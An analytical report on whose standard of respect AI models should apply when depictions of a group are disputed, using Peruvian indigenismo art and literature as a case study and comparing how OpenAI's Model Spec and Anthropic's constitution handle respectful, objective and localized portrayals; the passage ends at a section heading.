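# Whose standard of respect an AI system should use when depictions of a group are disputed

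## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

People ask AI systems to describe, illustrate and write fiction about groups such as nations, religions, trades and the inhabitants of a region in some past period. Several developers publish a model specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave. At least one such document contains an instruction to represent groups with respect but no indication of whose idea of respect should govern. The omission often does no harm, since nearly everyone would accept the same answer. It begins to matter when scholars of a group, the artists and writers who have depicted it, and its own members disagree about how to portray it. For example, a teacher might ask an AI system for a short text and a picture about villagers in the Andes in the 1930s, without specifying a style, sources or point of view.

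Outsiders made most of the admired depictions of those villagers, many of them as part of indigenismo, a movement in Latin American politics, art and scholarship that claimed to vindicate Indigenous peoples. The movement was led mostly by non-Indigenous people and was very influential in the early twentieth century. Later critics, including Indigenous writers, accused it of speaking in place of the people it set out to honour.

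In 1930 José Sabogal, the movement's leading painter in Peru, made a print called *India Huanca*. HASTA's *José Sabogal (1888-1956)*, an art-history profile, describes a woman with her eye shut and a strong, weathered face that suggests hardship and perseverance. A text in the same spirit would praise a silent, enduring people, close to the soil and descended from the Incas. Many educated readers in 1930 would have taken it as a tribute, and they knew of harsher views. PhotoAlliance's *Martín Chambi* quotes the Peruvian photographer as saying in 1936 that he had read that people in Chile thought Indians uncivilized and inferior to whites.

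A scholar today may find the same text disrespectful. New Books Network's *Portraits in the Andes*, an introduction to the literary scholar Jorge Coronado's book of that name, summarizes the book's argument that intellectuals "grafted their own notions of indigeneity onto their subjects". On this view, the silence and the endurance were the painter's idea, however warm the praise.

People in the villages might have disagreed with both the painter and the scholar. Coronado opens the book's first chapter, *Practice* (2018), with a portrait of two miners that Sebastián Rodríguez, a photographer for hire, took in the Peruvian highland town of Morococha in about 1930. The men sit relaxed with a beer on the table. The mine's workers came almost entirely from nearby Indigenous communities, and many spoke only Quechua, the most common Indigenous language of the Andes. Coronado remembers another portrait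 in the same archive, with the same pose and beer, of two foreign-looking men who were probably engineers or managers of the mining company. Coronado thinks the miners borrowed the pose and the custom of sitting for a portrait to present themselves as modern people. This is an inference from a pose and a memory, since the archives hold almost nothing but pictures. The anthropologist Deborah Poole instead saw peasant family portraits from Cuzco as resistance to the conventions of race and portraiture, not as acts of self-definition. Coronado objects that her reading oversimplifies the sitters and places them in a utopia outside power. Whichever reading is right, a villager who paid for a portrait with a beer on the table might not have cared for Sabogal's weathered face, or perhaps for a scholar's account of resistance.

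In this report, a *representation* is a depiction of a group in words, images or fiction. The political sense, in which a deputy represents a district, applies only where noted. A *representational norm* is a shared expectation about how a group may or should be depicted, such as the expectation in Sabogal's circle that a painter would give an Indigenous sitter dignity and regional dress. A *contested record* is a body of depictions whose accuracy or respectfulness is disputed among scholars, among the people depicted, or between the two groups. The teacher's request draws on a contested record, though the teacher may not know it.

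### Accuracy, respect and entitlement

People may object that a depiction is inaccurate, that it is disrespectful, or that its maker had no right to produce it. They often raise all three objections together, but different evidence is relevant to each.

Accuracy concerns what is or was the case, and sometimes observation is enough to settle it. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, held workshops with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. The participants proposed prompts about their own cultures, judged the images an AI model produced, and then discussed the results for about four hours. Sri Lankans could not get a correct picture of the Lotus Tower in Colombo, and nobody had to debate this because the images could be compared with the one real tower.

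In other cases the evidence is missing. Chambi's photograph *Campesinos Testifying*, from about 1929, shows six barefoot peasants in the Cuzco courthouse. According to an essay from the Museum of Modern Art in New York, researchers have found no written record of whether they were plaintiffs or defendants. A descendant of one of the lawyers in the picture told Coronado that they stood accused of trying to assassinate a landowner. If the teacher's handout captioned the picture "villagers seek justice", the caption might be false. The dispute would still be about accuracy, even if the court file that could settle it never turned up.

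People can agree on every fact about a group and still disagree about whether a depiction respects it. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant defended images of women in traditional clothes because women in a bazaar do dress that way. Another answered that all the pictures showed the same culture and that one in four could show a woman from a modern part of society. Neither denied that such women exist, but they disagreed about what the pictures as a set conveyed about their country. Other participants made a similar complaint about beards, which many Pakistani men wear but which called up a Western stereotype when they appeared in picture after picture.

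A false picture may also please the person in it. Hemi Press' *Martín Chambi* describes how Andean studios of the 1920s retouched portraits to whiten the sitters, and connects the practice with the sitters' own desires. It adds that Chambi never whitened his self-portraits. A historian could call a whitened portrait inaccurate, and a critic could call it a product of racism, but neither would have shown that the studio failed to respect the customer's wishes.

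Disputes about entitlement concern who should make a depiction. José Carlos Mariátegui, a Peruvian Marxist critic and an early theorist of indigenismo, wrote in 1928 that indigenista literature had to "idealize and stylize" the Indian because it was still a literature of mestizos, people of mixed Indigenous and Spanish descent. He expected Indigenous people to write their own literature later. Mariátegui attributed a limit on accuracy to the writers' identity, which shows how easily the disputes can be confused. They are still separable, since a reader can grant that an outsider's story about a village is true and kind and still hold that someone from the village should have told it.

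An insider's authorship does not settle the other two disputes either. Chambi came from an Indigenous family, grew up speaking Quechua, and declared in 1936 that "my people speak through my photographs". Yet Smarthistory, an art-history site, says his portrait of a very tall man named Sihuana "both celebrated and romanticized" Peru's Indigenous population. Who commissioned a picture may also matter. Rodríguez photographed the miners at their own wish, but he also took the identification pictures for the mining company's files. A language model belongs to no community, so anyone who objects on grounds of authorship may object to every answer it could give, or may instead ask whose words and pictures it was trained on.

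### Change over time and disagreement at one time

Part of the teacher's problem is that standards change over time. Mariátegui used *indio*, the ordinary word in 1928. In *Indígenas mestizos*, the anthropologist Marisol de la Cadena (2004) calls it a label that people use to insult, and observes that Indigenous movements seldom adopt it and prefer names such as Quechua or Aymara, though some have reclaimed it. Details of daily life change as well. A participant in workshops that Qadri and colleagues ran recalled a mother and a grandmother who covered their heads, and said that no woman in a Punjabi village does so now. A picture with covered heads would be right for the grandmother's youth but wrong for the present. The teacher therefore needs clothes that suit the 1930s and words that suit pupils reading today.

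But people in 1930 had different standards. According to ICAA, an archive of Latin American art at the Museum of Fine Arts, Houston, visitors to Sabogal's first exhibition in Lima, in 1919, had misgivings about his "ugly Indians", but Mariátegui fully supported the paintings. By the mid-1930s, according to ICAA, a strong movement had formed against the style, which its opponents saw as official and exclusive.

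Some of the people depicted published their own objections. In 1921 officials and newspapers in the Cuzco region described Indigenous villagers as rebels and even as cannibals. Delegates from the district of Livitaca replied in a Cuzco newspaper that they planned no uprising and sought only justice and guarantees from the authorities. The following year Luis Felipe Aguilar, a lawyer and an ardent defender of Indians, wrote that they lacked intelligent and prestigious leaders. De la Cadena sets such statements beside the delegates' letters, and the contrast weakens Aguilar's description. A sympathetic outsider and the people he described disagreed within about a year of each other, so we cannot choose between their views by appealing to "the standards of the time".

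Members of one group may also disagree with each other. In the early 1990s de la Cadena followed Alejandro Condori, the leader of a Cuzco troupe that performs a dance about travelling llama-drivers. In Condori's home village, one part of the dance includes open sexual play. In the city, Condori reduced that part to a plain circle and hid the sexual meaning in the words of the song, because spectators laughed and, as Condori put it, respect was lost. Other troupes kept the sexual play. Condori regarded their version as mockery and insisted that Condori's own troupe danced in the authentic old way. A writer who asked "the community" how to describe this dance would get at least two answers.

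Disagreement over what a word means can also be mistaken for a change in its meaning over time. *¿Son los mestizos híbridos?* (de la Cadena, 2006) compares two early uses of the word *mestizo*. Garcilaso de la Vega, writing in 1609, applied it to the children of Spaniards and Indians and proudly called himself one. Guaman Poma de Ayala, in about 1615, applied it to an Indigenous noble who married an Indigenous woman of tribute-paying rank, with no Spaniard involved. These two meanings were in use within a few years of each other, and de la Cadena argues that later racial science mixed with the older meanings without cancelling them. Disagreement over who is mestizo also affects official figures. The American economist who directed a census of Cuzco in 1912 trained the interviewers to go by skin colour, reasoning that mestizos would try to pass as white and many Indians as mestizos. A text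 that cites the resulting numbers repeats the decision to overrule what people called themselves.

The distinction matters to anyone who writes a rule. When a norm has changed, adding a date to the text or revising the rule may be enough, but when two communities hold different norms today, the writer of even the most up-to-date rule still has to decide how to handle the difference.

### How a model comes to have a default

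A *default* is what a model does when no one has given it other instructions. Its default portrait of an Andean villager, for example, comes from training, and no one writes it deliberately. Training has two broad stages.

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. In the first stage of training, developers run it on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the words that follow. If texts that mention Andean peasants keep calling them stoic, the model learns to give "stoic" a high probability in that context. Image generators depend on their training data in a similar way, since developers train them largely on captioned pictures.

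Different groups have written that material in very unequal amounts. The intellectuals of Lima and Cuzco had journals, publishers and exhibitions, while the villagers' letters are in old newspapers and court archives. Coronado notes that the portraits ordinary Andeans ordered for themselves circulated without titles, and that families and small collections still hold some of them. An image generator is unlikely to learn anything from an uncaptioned picture kept by a family. A model can therefore reproduce the outsiders' view of the 1930s without anyone having chosen it, because outsiders produced more of what survives in a usable form.

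In the second stage, developers train the model towards answers they want. They write sample answers for it to imitate, and they ask people to compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. They can use these comparisons to train a second model that predicts human preferences, then adjust the original model towards answers that score well. They may also have people, or another model, judge answers against a written specification. This stage can soften the effects of the first stage: it may remove an insulting word, add a caution, or make the villagers less uniformly sad. It also introduces the judges' own norms about how groups should be depicted. Qadri and colleagues, of Google Research, write that the power to decide how AI should depict a culture now lies with AI researchers and anonymous evaluators, who often have little experience of the societies in question. They are writing about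 how images are evaluated, but the same concern applies to training wherever developers use similar judgements to adjust a model.

A correction that suits one place can fail in another. A participant from Kashmir said that pictures of women in hijabs might count as diversity in a rich Western country, but in Kashmir, where most people are Muslim, they show the majority. This participant also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women of other religions.

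Users can override a default by asking for something else. The teacher could request the style of the indigenista painters, or a text that relies on villagers' own letters. But a teacher who does not know that the record is disputed has no reason to ask, and gets whatever default the two stages of training produced.

A model's default differs from a textbook author's habit in the number of people in that position. Suppose seven in ten available sources portray the villagers one way and three in ten another, and ten thousand teachers prepare the lesson. If each teacher picked a source at random, about 7,000 classes would see the first portrayal and about 3,000 the second, and teachers who compared notes would discover both. If they all asked a model that always gave its most probable answer, all 10,000 classes would see the first. Real models vary their answers somewhat, so the result would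 usually be less extreme, although the second stage of training tends to reduce that variation. A mistake in the default spreads in the same way, and so does a correction. A few words about respect in a specification can therefore affect far more classrooms than the same words in one publisher's style guide.

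## What published model specifications say about depicting groups

The instruction to represent groups with respect comes from OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public specification for the models behind ChatGPT. In the edition of 27 October 2025, it appears in the section "Assume an objective point of view". Anthropic issued a similar document, a constitution for its model Claude, in January 2026, and Microsoft published a rulebook in September, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, observe that developers around the world have begun to publish specifications, and that little independent guidance exists on how to write one. The OpenAI and Anthropic texts are worth comparing because OpenAI relies mostly on ranked rules with examples, while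 Anthropic relies mostly on the model's judgement.

### The sentence on respect

OpenAI wants the model to supply proper cultural context and represent "the group" with respect when presenting "less mainstream cultural, religious, or political traditions or institutions". The relevant section of its model specification does not define respect.

"Less mainstream" makes sense only if the expected reader is outside the group. People who settle their disputes before a council of elders see the council as ordinary, and may find a court in the capital strange. It is reasonable to guess that most ChatGPT users are outsiders, but a pupil from a Quechua-speaking family may also read the teacher's handout.

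The sentence is also narrower than it looks, because it concerns traditions and institutions and refers to the group only as the people who have them. It clearly covers an explanation of how a village assembly works, but it covers a portrait of a village woman, such as Sabogal's print, only on a strained reading of "tradition" that includes her face and shawl.

The paragraph's opening words, "When an objective stance is appropriate", also limit the duty of respect. Earlier in the same section, OpenAI tells the model to help with roleplay and creative work without imposing an objective point of view. Read literally, the section requires respect in a factual handout about Andean villagers but may not require it in a short story about them. The teacher could use both in one lesson, and the pupils might well learn more about the villagers from the story.

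The neighbouring instructions partly clarify what "respect" means. On sensitive topics, the model should avoid subjective terms unless it quotes someone or cites a source. It therefore shouldn't call the villagers stoic in its own voice, but it could report that Sabogal's circle saw them that way. The model should also describe significant views fairly, present the strongest arguments for each, and give each view attention based on how widely people accept it and how much evidence supports it.

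The most widely accepted view of a group may differ from the one best supported by evidence. The Livitaca delegates' letter of 1921 is strong evidence of how they wished the public to see them, but outside officials and journalists had far more influence over what educated readers accepted. A model that went by acceptance would mention the letter only briefly, while one that went by evidence might base the whole text on it. OpenAI mentions both measures without ranking them. Its preference for "reliable sources" may also favour the officials and journalists, whose work is easier to find.

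### When criticism belongs in an answer

OpenAI illustrates many of its rules with examples, usually a request with one answer marked compliant and another marked as a violation. One example in the objectivity section concerns the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A user asks what a jirga is and whether people in Afghanistan still use them. The compliant answer describes the council and explains that people value its decisions because they are trusted locally, especially where formal courts are hard to reach. It then mentions criticism that some rulings conflict with national law or international human rights standards, and ends by saying that jirgas are important to many communities. The violation calls the jirga a tribal council and recommends that modern courts replace it. OpenAI labels that answer "Judgmental and shows no cultural respect".

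Respect is therefore compatible with criticism, even criticism the user did not request. But another example in the same section seems to discourage such criticism. A user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The compliant answer begins with "Absolutely!", describes history, freedoms and family warmly, and leaves how to celebrate up to the user. The answer marked as a violation moves quickly to the nation's failings, marginalized communities and causes the user might support. OpenAI objects that this answer implies a correct approach, "with heavy-handed emphasis on critical reflection and activism".

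An unsympathetic reader could conclude that OpenAI holds unfamiliar traditions to a stricter standard, because the Afghan council gets a sentence of unrequested criticism and the national holiday gets none. Under that standard, respect would mean being polite about other people's traditions but loyal to one's own.

A better reading is based on what each user wanted. The first asked for information about jirgas, which includes the objections to them. The second wanted reassurance about a personal choice, but the bad answer gave a lesson instead. The jirga answer also limits criticism to one sentence and attributes it to other people, whereas most of the bad holiday answer is criticism that tells the user how to behave.

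A third example, from a nearby section, partly supports this reading. When a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, OpenAI's example of a violation dwells on the square's place in Chinese history and national pride and omits the killings of 1989. The compliant answer describes the massacre and the censorship that followed. The square is a national symbol, like the holiday, but the answer should include the painful part because the user asked what happened. The parallel is imperfect because the massacre is a fact, while the complaint about jirgas is an evaluation.

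The jirga and holiday examples differ both in the kind of question and in how familiar the tradition is, so a model could learn to treat either difference as the reason for the different answers. Whoever writes a rule of this kind could remove the ambiguity by adding a pair of examples with the questions swapped. To be consistent, the answer to "What is Independence Day, and do people still celebrate it?" should mention those who object to the holiday. The answer to "Is it OK for me to take my dispute to a jirga?" should respect the user's choice, perhaps with practical information about its legal effect.

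The better reading gives clear results for two requests in the Andean case. A user who asks what indigenismo was should learn what its admirers valued and what its critics said. A user who asks whether it is all right to hang a Sabogal print at home should not get a lecture on cultural appropriation. The teacher's request matches neither, because the teacher wants a depiction and hasn't asked about the dispute. If the model wrote in the painters' spirit without comment, pupils would take a contested portrayal as fact. Adding two paragraphs of politics would come close to the bad holiday answer. A short attribution, such as a caption identifying whose style the text follows, seems consistent with all three examples.

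The jirga answer also has a weakness. It doesn't name any critics of jirgas, and the standards it says they appeal to come from the state and international bodies, so a reader could easily conclude that the communities approve and outsiders object. OpenAI's example doesn't mention any Afghan who has lived under a jirga's rulings and opposes them. An answer can describe an institution respectfully and still present its defenders' view as the whole group's. Alejandro Condori's quarrel with the other Cuzco dance troupes shows how much disagreement a phrase like "many communities" can hide.

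OpenAI also limits neutrality by saying that the model should clearly state that fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong. If a user asks about a council ruling that gives a girl in marriage to end a feud, the jirga example suggests a balanced answer with context, while the human-rights clause suggests a plain judgement. The model could explain the institution neutrally and still condemn the ruling, but OpenAI leaves the model to work that out.

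### What a local standard of respect can change

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority in what it calls the chain of command, and assigns each section of its Model Spec to one of the levels. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules, which only OpenAI can change, come second, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines. A user or developer can change a user-level default only by explicit instruction, but context alone can displace a guideline. For example, a request for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

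Several of these levels bear on how a model depicts people:

| Instruction, October 2025 | Level | Consequence for a local standard |
|---|---|---|
| No hateful content about protected groups | Root | Local custom cannot license a slur, though the model may quote one for criticism or teaching |
| Fairness, with the same standards in similar situations | Root | Local custom cannot justify favouring one group in a decision |
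| Objective point of view, including the sentence on respect | User | A user or developer can replace it, but only explicitly |
| No topic is off limits | Guideline | Context may be enough to displace it |

Despite their rank, the root rules only partly cover how groups are portrayed. The ban on hateful content covers insults and language that demeans or dehumanizes. It would stop a model from repeating as its own view the 1921 claim that villagers were cannibals, but it would not prohibit a flattering stereotype. The fairness rule deals mainly with decisions. In its example, two pupils, Mike and Maria, submit the same proof and must receive the same mark. The call for consistent standards could extend to portrayal. A model that describes Lima's lawyers as individuals would then have to describe villagers as individuals too, but OpenAI does not draw that conclusion.

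Most disputes over respectful depiction therefore fall at the user level. OpenAI also promises that in its consumer products, including ChatGPT, customization, personalization and localization (adapting a product to a country or region) will never override any principle above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. Objectivity is a user-level principle, which ranks above a guideline, so a Peruvian edition of ChatGPT could not drop the balanced account in favour of one community's preferred portrayal.

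Local standards still have a role, because a model has to decide what "respect" means in each answer, and using them to interpret a vague term does not override a rule. If people in a region consider *indio* an insult, a model that writes "Quechua villagers" instead is applying the sentence on respect. But if local people demanded that the model omit every critic of a revered painter, complying would break the instruction to describe significant views fairly. One way to draw the line is to ask whether the model can follow the local standard without violating the rest of the section. Local standards for names, forms of address and which scenes to show will usually pass this test, but a ban on mentioning a serious dispute will not.

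Some communities ask outsiders not to describe certain things, such as a ceremony that outsiders are not supposed to see. OpenAI's statement that no topic is off limits is only a guideline, so as written, localization could override it. The default against lying would still limit what an assistant could leave out. That default ranks at the user level and covers withholding information that would materially change what a user understands. It might be acceptable to omit the details of a private rite, but not a massacre.

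The legal exception favours groups that control a state. If a parliament passes a law about how textbooks or media portray the nation, OpenAI may adapt ChatGPT to that law under the commitment. An Indigenous people without its own legislature can rely only on how "respect" is interpreted, or on users who ask for its standard by name.

Developers have more freedom, because OpenAI encourages but does not require them to honour the limit on localization in their own products. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer from the viewpoint of an opponent of affirmative action, and the compliant answer does so. By the same reasoning, a school publisher in Cuzco could instruct the model to follow a guide written by a Quechua organization. OpenAI concedes in a note to the example that the user may not know the developer has changed the default. The publisher would therefore have to tell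 pupils that it had chosen a standard for the text if it wanted them to know.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of how the company writes the document, gives trust as the reason for making objectivity hard to shift. Tone may adapt to the situation, but truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A user who writes in Quechua from a village near Cuzco might therefore get a different tone but would not automatically get that village's account of its past. This protects users from a model that guesses their politics from their language. However, the people most likely to have a local standard must know about the default before they can change it.

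### The revisions of 2026

OpenAI has changed the Model Spec at least twice since the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revision of 18 August dealt with teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and a model's capabilities and limits, along with some small changes and copy edits. The larger revision, on 29 October, reorganized the spec around five values, adjusted some defaults and removed most detailed guidance on style, according to the release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Neither note mentions the sentence on respect or the jirga example, but a change described only as a small edit or an adjusted default could have affected either. It is therefore safest to check the latest edition before quoting them as current policy.

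The framework around them appears to have survived. Constantin reports that under the October edition the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged and the red-line principles entirely unchanged. The red-line principles include the limit on localization, so the reasoning about local standards still holds as long as objectivity still has more authority than a guideline.

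Two additions affect whose standard counts. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the value called "care" includes attention to the circumstances of people affected and adherence to relevant social and professional norms. An answer can affect a depicted group that takes no part in the conversation, so the first addition gives its members a stronger claim to consideration than the sentence on respect did. The second raises the earlier difficulty again, because the norms of the teacher's school, of Peruvian historians and of the villagers' descendants are all relevant to the handout and may conflict.

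The other addition concerns users who have overlooked something relevant. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Mowshowitz quotes a passage of the new text under which the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences. The model may raise such points, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has made. For the teacher who does not know that the record is disputed, this favours briefly mentioning the dispute over staying silent or quietly switching to the standard the model prefers.

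### Claude's constitution and the appeal to judgement

Anthropic sets a few firm limits in Claude's constitution and otherwise mostly explains its reasons, hoping the model will apply them sensibly to new cases. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision, if anything, widened the gap.

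The passage in the constitution closest to the jirga example concerns tarot cards. If a user asks what a card means, Claude can give the meaning tarot readers give it without discussing whether the cards predict anything. Anthropic does not count this as deceptive, because the framework is clear from context and the user can always ask what Claude thinks of tarot. Anthropic advises more care where a practice could do harm, as with alternative medicine.

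Applied to groups, the tarot example allows a description from the inside. Claude could explain a ritual as its participants understand it, or a Sabogal painting as its admirers saw it in 1930. The example also allows clear context to set the framework, which OpenAI reserves for an explicit instruction. But tarot readers broadly agree on what the cards mean, and a question about a card points to their framework. A request for a text about Andean villagers could belong to the painters' framework, the critics' or the villagers' own. The tarot example doesn't show which to use when nothing in the request selects one.

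Anthropic also worries that Claude, because it talks with so many people, could shift public opinion or make people's views more alike. Its constitution therefore asks Claude to be wary of reducing the world's diversity, to offer balanced information on contested political questions, and to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Businesses can turn off the default of giving balanced perspectives, for instance in an app for practising one-sided debate. The two companies largely agree on this point.

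The constitution makes the concern about scale more concrete with a thought experiment in which Claude imagines 1,000 users sending the same message and chooses the response that works best as a policy for all of them. The exercise suits requests that a few people might misuse. It also partly fits the teacher's case. A thousand teachers would include some in Lima, some in Cuzco and some who had never heard of indigenismo, and a text that states its point of view would serve more of them than one that hides it. But the exercise leaves out the villagers and their descendants unless they are among the users sending the message, so a depiction could suit every sender and still offend most of the people it depicts.

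The constitution's remarks on pluralism partly make up for this. Anthropic wants Claude to be a presence that people across traditions, religions and worldviews would have reason to welcome, and says this does not mean pleasing everyone. "Reason to welcome" is a more demanding standard than "respect" because it directs attention to what the people affected could reasonably accept. But Claude still has to guess at their reasons, and its guesses come from the same training that produced the default portrait of the villager.

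OpenAI argues that explicit rules are needed because greater intelligence does not determine which trade-offs a model should make when people disagree about values. It says written rules let outsiders see whether a behaviour is intended, dispute it and measure it. If the only rule were to be "helpful and safe", people would have nothing specific to debate and the model would settle every case itself. The argument is sound, but it counts against OpenAI's own instruction to "represent the group with respect". That instruction is about as open as "be helpful and safe", and only one example makes it much more specific.

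Such a system relies heavily on examples. OpenAI uses few of them and tries to place them near difficult boundaries. The bad answer in the jirga example is not near one, since hardly anyone who cared about cultural respect would defend it. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples added in October 2026 have answers so overdetermined that they fail to teach what to do in hard cases. A harder jirga example would compare an answer that the jirga's elders would endorse with one that their local critics would endorse, and explain the choice between them.

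A rule with examples lets an outsider point to the line that an answer broke, but it may not cover the case at hand, just as OpenAI's rule does not cover the teacher's story. An appeal to judgement applies to every case, but two models with different training could both follow it and produce opposite results. For depictions of groups, the better choice probably depends on who will check the answers. A specific rule is more useful to a Quechua organization that wants to complain about a portrayal, but much of that advantage disappears if nobody outside the company will check.

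### Who wrote the texts

OpenAI employees write the Model Spec. According to OpenAI, anyone at the company can comment or propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text directly, and a broad group approves the final version, including staff from research, product, safety, policy, legal and communications. OpenAI also draws on feedback forms, published criticism and a public consultation programme it calls collective alignment.

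OpenAI says that consultation contributed to improvements it made to two chapters in September 2025. One of them, "Seek the truth together", includes the objectivity section, which contains the sentence on respect. The company does not specify which lines changed in response. Input from the general public would be a poor guide to how a small group wishes to appear, because few respondents would belong to that group.

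OpenAI also names scientific objectivity and deliberative discourse as intellectual sources for its objectivity section. It acknowledges that the principle may be controversial, because a model may stay neutral on matters that some people find wrong or offensive, but argues that an assistant should help humanity, not shape it. OpenAI's earlier *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gave a related reason when it encouraged thoughtful answers to culturally sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. These reasons support restraint in argument but help less with a picture, because an illustrator has to choose a face, clothes and a posture, and no posture is neutral in the way that a list of arguments can be.

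Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, led the writing of the company's constitution, and Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, wrote substantial parts. Anthropic also sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. In an earlier experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, it drew principles from a sample of the American public. Experts can catch errors that a survey would miss, but neither method lets a depicted group decide how it is portrayed.

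### Whether models follow their specifications

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully match the Model Spec and gives several causes. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. It also cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers elsewhere. The last two problems are likely to affect depictions of small groups, since few training examples will concern any one group.

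The company has released test scenarios that cover as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of examples. It reports broad improvement from older to newer models, though a small part of this comes from judging the older models by rules written later. Because there are so few examples per statement, a good overall score is weak evidence that a model follows any single clause, including the one on respect.

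*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is an outside check on whether models follow their developers' specifications. The program splits a specification into separate statements about behaviour, generates prompts aimed at each one, and uses other models to judge whether the answers comply. The judges include the developer's own models, since the researchers reason that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules as judged by its own evaluator. Across 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements, they found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent.

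That is a substantial failure on a lenient test, but passing it would be weak evidence of respect in particular. Suppose a model has learned from the books of the 1930s that a silent, enduring villager is a dignified one, and it writes the handout accordingly. A second model from the same company, trained on much the same books, could then judge that the handout is respectful and meets the specification, even though nobody has asked the people depicted.

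## How indigenismo portrayed Indigenous peoples

Writers and painters who showed Andean villagers as silent and enduring were arguing against people who thought the villagers inferior by nature. A similar argument had taken place at Valladolid in 1550, where the humanist Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda maintained that Indians were natural slaves and the Dominican bishop Bartolomé de las Casas argued for peaceful colonization. The historian Marc Becker notes in *Indigenismo* (2011) that Las Casas stayed loyal to Church and Crown and wanted to convert the Indians and assimilate them into the Spanish kingdom. Many indigenistas took much the same position four centuries later, defending Indigenous peoples against contempt while still wanting to change them.

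By the late nineteenth century, people who considered Indigenous peoples inferior were appealing to science. Officials under Porfirio Díaz, who ruled Mexico until 1911, borrowed from social Darwinism and hoped to build the nation on a European model. The anthropologist Manuel Gamio replied in his manifesto *Forjando Patria* ("Forging a Fatherland", 1916) that "the Indian has intellectual qualities comparable to those of any race". He attributed the differences to education and environment. In 1940, the Mexican president Lázaro Cárdenas still thought it necessary to tell an international audience that "organic incapacity" did not explain why many Indigenous groups lived in isolation. He blamed geography and oppressive political systems in the speech, which is reprinted in Cárdenas, Avila Camacho and colleagues' *Los presidentes de México* (1988).

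Indigenistas were also responding to a friendlier tradition. Novelists after independence had often portrayed Indigenous people as noble savages, as the Ecuadorian Juan León Mera did in *Cumandá* (1879), a love story about the Shuar of the Amazon. Scholars call this romantic literature *indianista*, which is distinct from indianismo, the later political current led by Indigenous thinkers. Indigenistas claimed that, unlike the racial theorists and the romantics, they had observed Indigenous life firsthand.

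### A plea to an educated visitor

Clorinda Matto de Turner made that claim explicitly. She came from Cusco and translated many texts from Spanish into Quechua, as Berg recounts in *Clorinda Matto de Turner (1852-1909)*. Her 1889 novel *Aves sin nido* ("Birds without a Nest") caused an uproar among Peruvian readers because it described corruption and exploitation in a small Andean town. In the preface, she compares the novel to a photograph of a people's vices and virtues and reports fifteen years of observation.

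The story opens in the village of Kíllac. Marcela Yupanqui waits until her husband Juan has left for the fields with his oxen, then goes to the house of Lucía Marín, a well-dressed woman who has recently moved there with her own husband. Marcela begs for help in the name of the Virgin. A year earlier, wool buyers left ten pesos in the couple's hut, and the buyers now expect two quintals of wool in return, about 92 kilograms. The priest has seized the potato crop to pay for her mother-in-law's funeral. Marcela must soon serve a turn of labour in his house, and she says women who do so come out "looking at the ground", which hints at sexual abuse. Lucía, eager to learn the customs of the Indians, assures her that there will be a remedy.

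This scene uses the suffering victim and the rescue by an educated outsider, two devices that later indigenistas used repeatedly. Marcela does speak, and she knows what she owes and to whom. Kíllac also belongs to a specific time, since its debts and labour duties are those of a particular economy. But Marcela doesn't propose a remedy herself. She tells Lucía that she has the face of the Virgin and waits for her to act.

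Matto had reasons for thinking this respectful. She wrote that she loved the Indigenous race tenderly, found its customs charming in their simplicity, and had seen the "abjection" to which priests, governors, caciques and mayors reduced it. She also complained that if such things had happened in Switzerland, Provence or Savoy, some poet or novelist would have made them immortal, which implies that villagers near Cusco deserved literature as much as Swiss villagers did. Matto hoped that readers would watch more closely whom they sent to govern remote towns, and that the Church would let priests marry. Failing that, she hoped readers would at least feel pity. Evoking pity requires showing someone who suffers, so the first device follows fairly directly from her purpose.

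This respect was conditional. According to *La novela Aves sin nido* (2020), a study of the novel's legal and political setting, the critic Antonio Cornejo Polar places the novel within a national project that would include Indigenous people after a process of adaptation. Matto's affection could also take a form that few readers would now accept. In her next novel, *Índole* (1891), she introduces the servant Lorenzo Wilca as faithful to his master as a dog, although she sympathetically attributes his occasional abjectness to the oppression of his race.

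The next generation of novelists wrote less tenderly. In *Raza de bronce* (1919), the Bolivian Alcides Arguedas attacked large landowners' treatment of Indigenous workers, as did the Ecuadorian Jorge Icaza in *Huasipungo* (1934). According to Becker, such novels portrayed Indigenous people as primitive, ignorant and unable to improve their lives without outside help, and their authors recommended no remedy except, in some cases, education. The charge of helplessness is a little too general. A huasipungo was a plot of land that an estate allowed a worker in exchange for labour, and at the end of Icaza's novel the workers rise against eviction on their own initiative and soldiers kill them. The brutality in these novels supported their argument much as charm had supported Matto's, because readers who saw contented villagers would have had no reason to object to the estates.

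### Ancient heroes and living villagers

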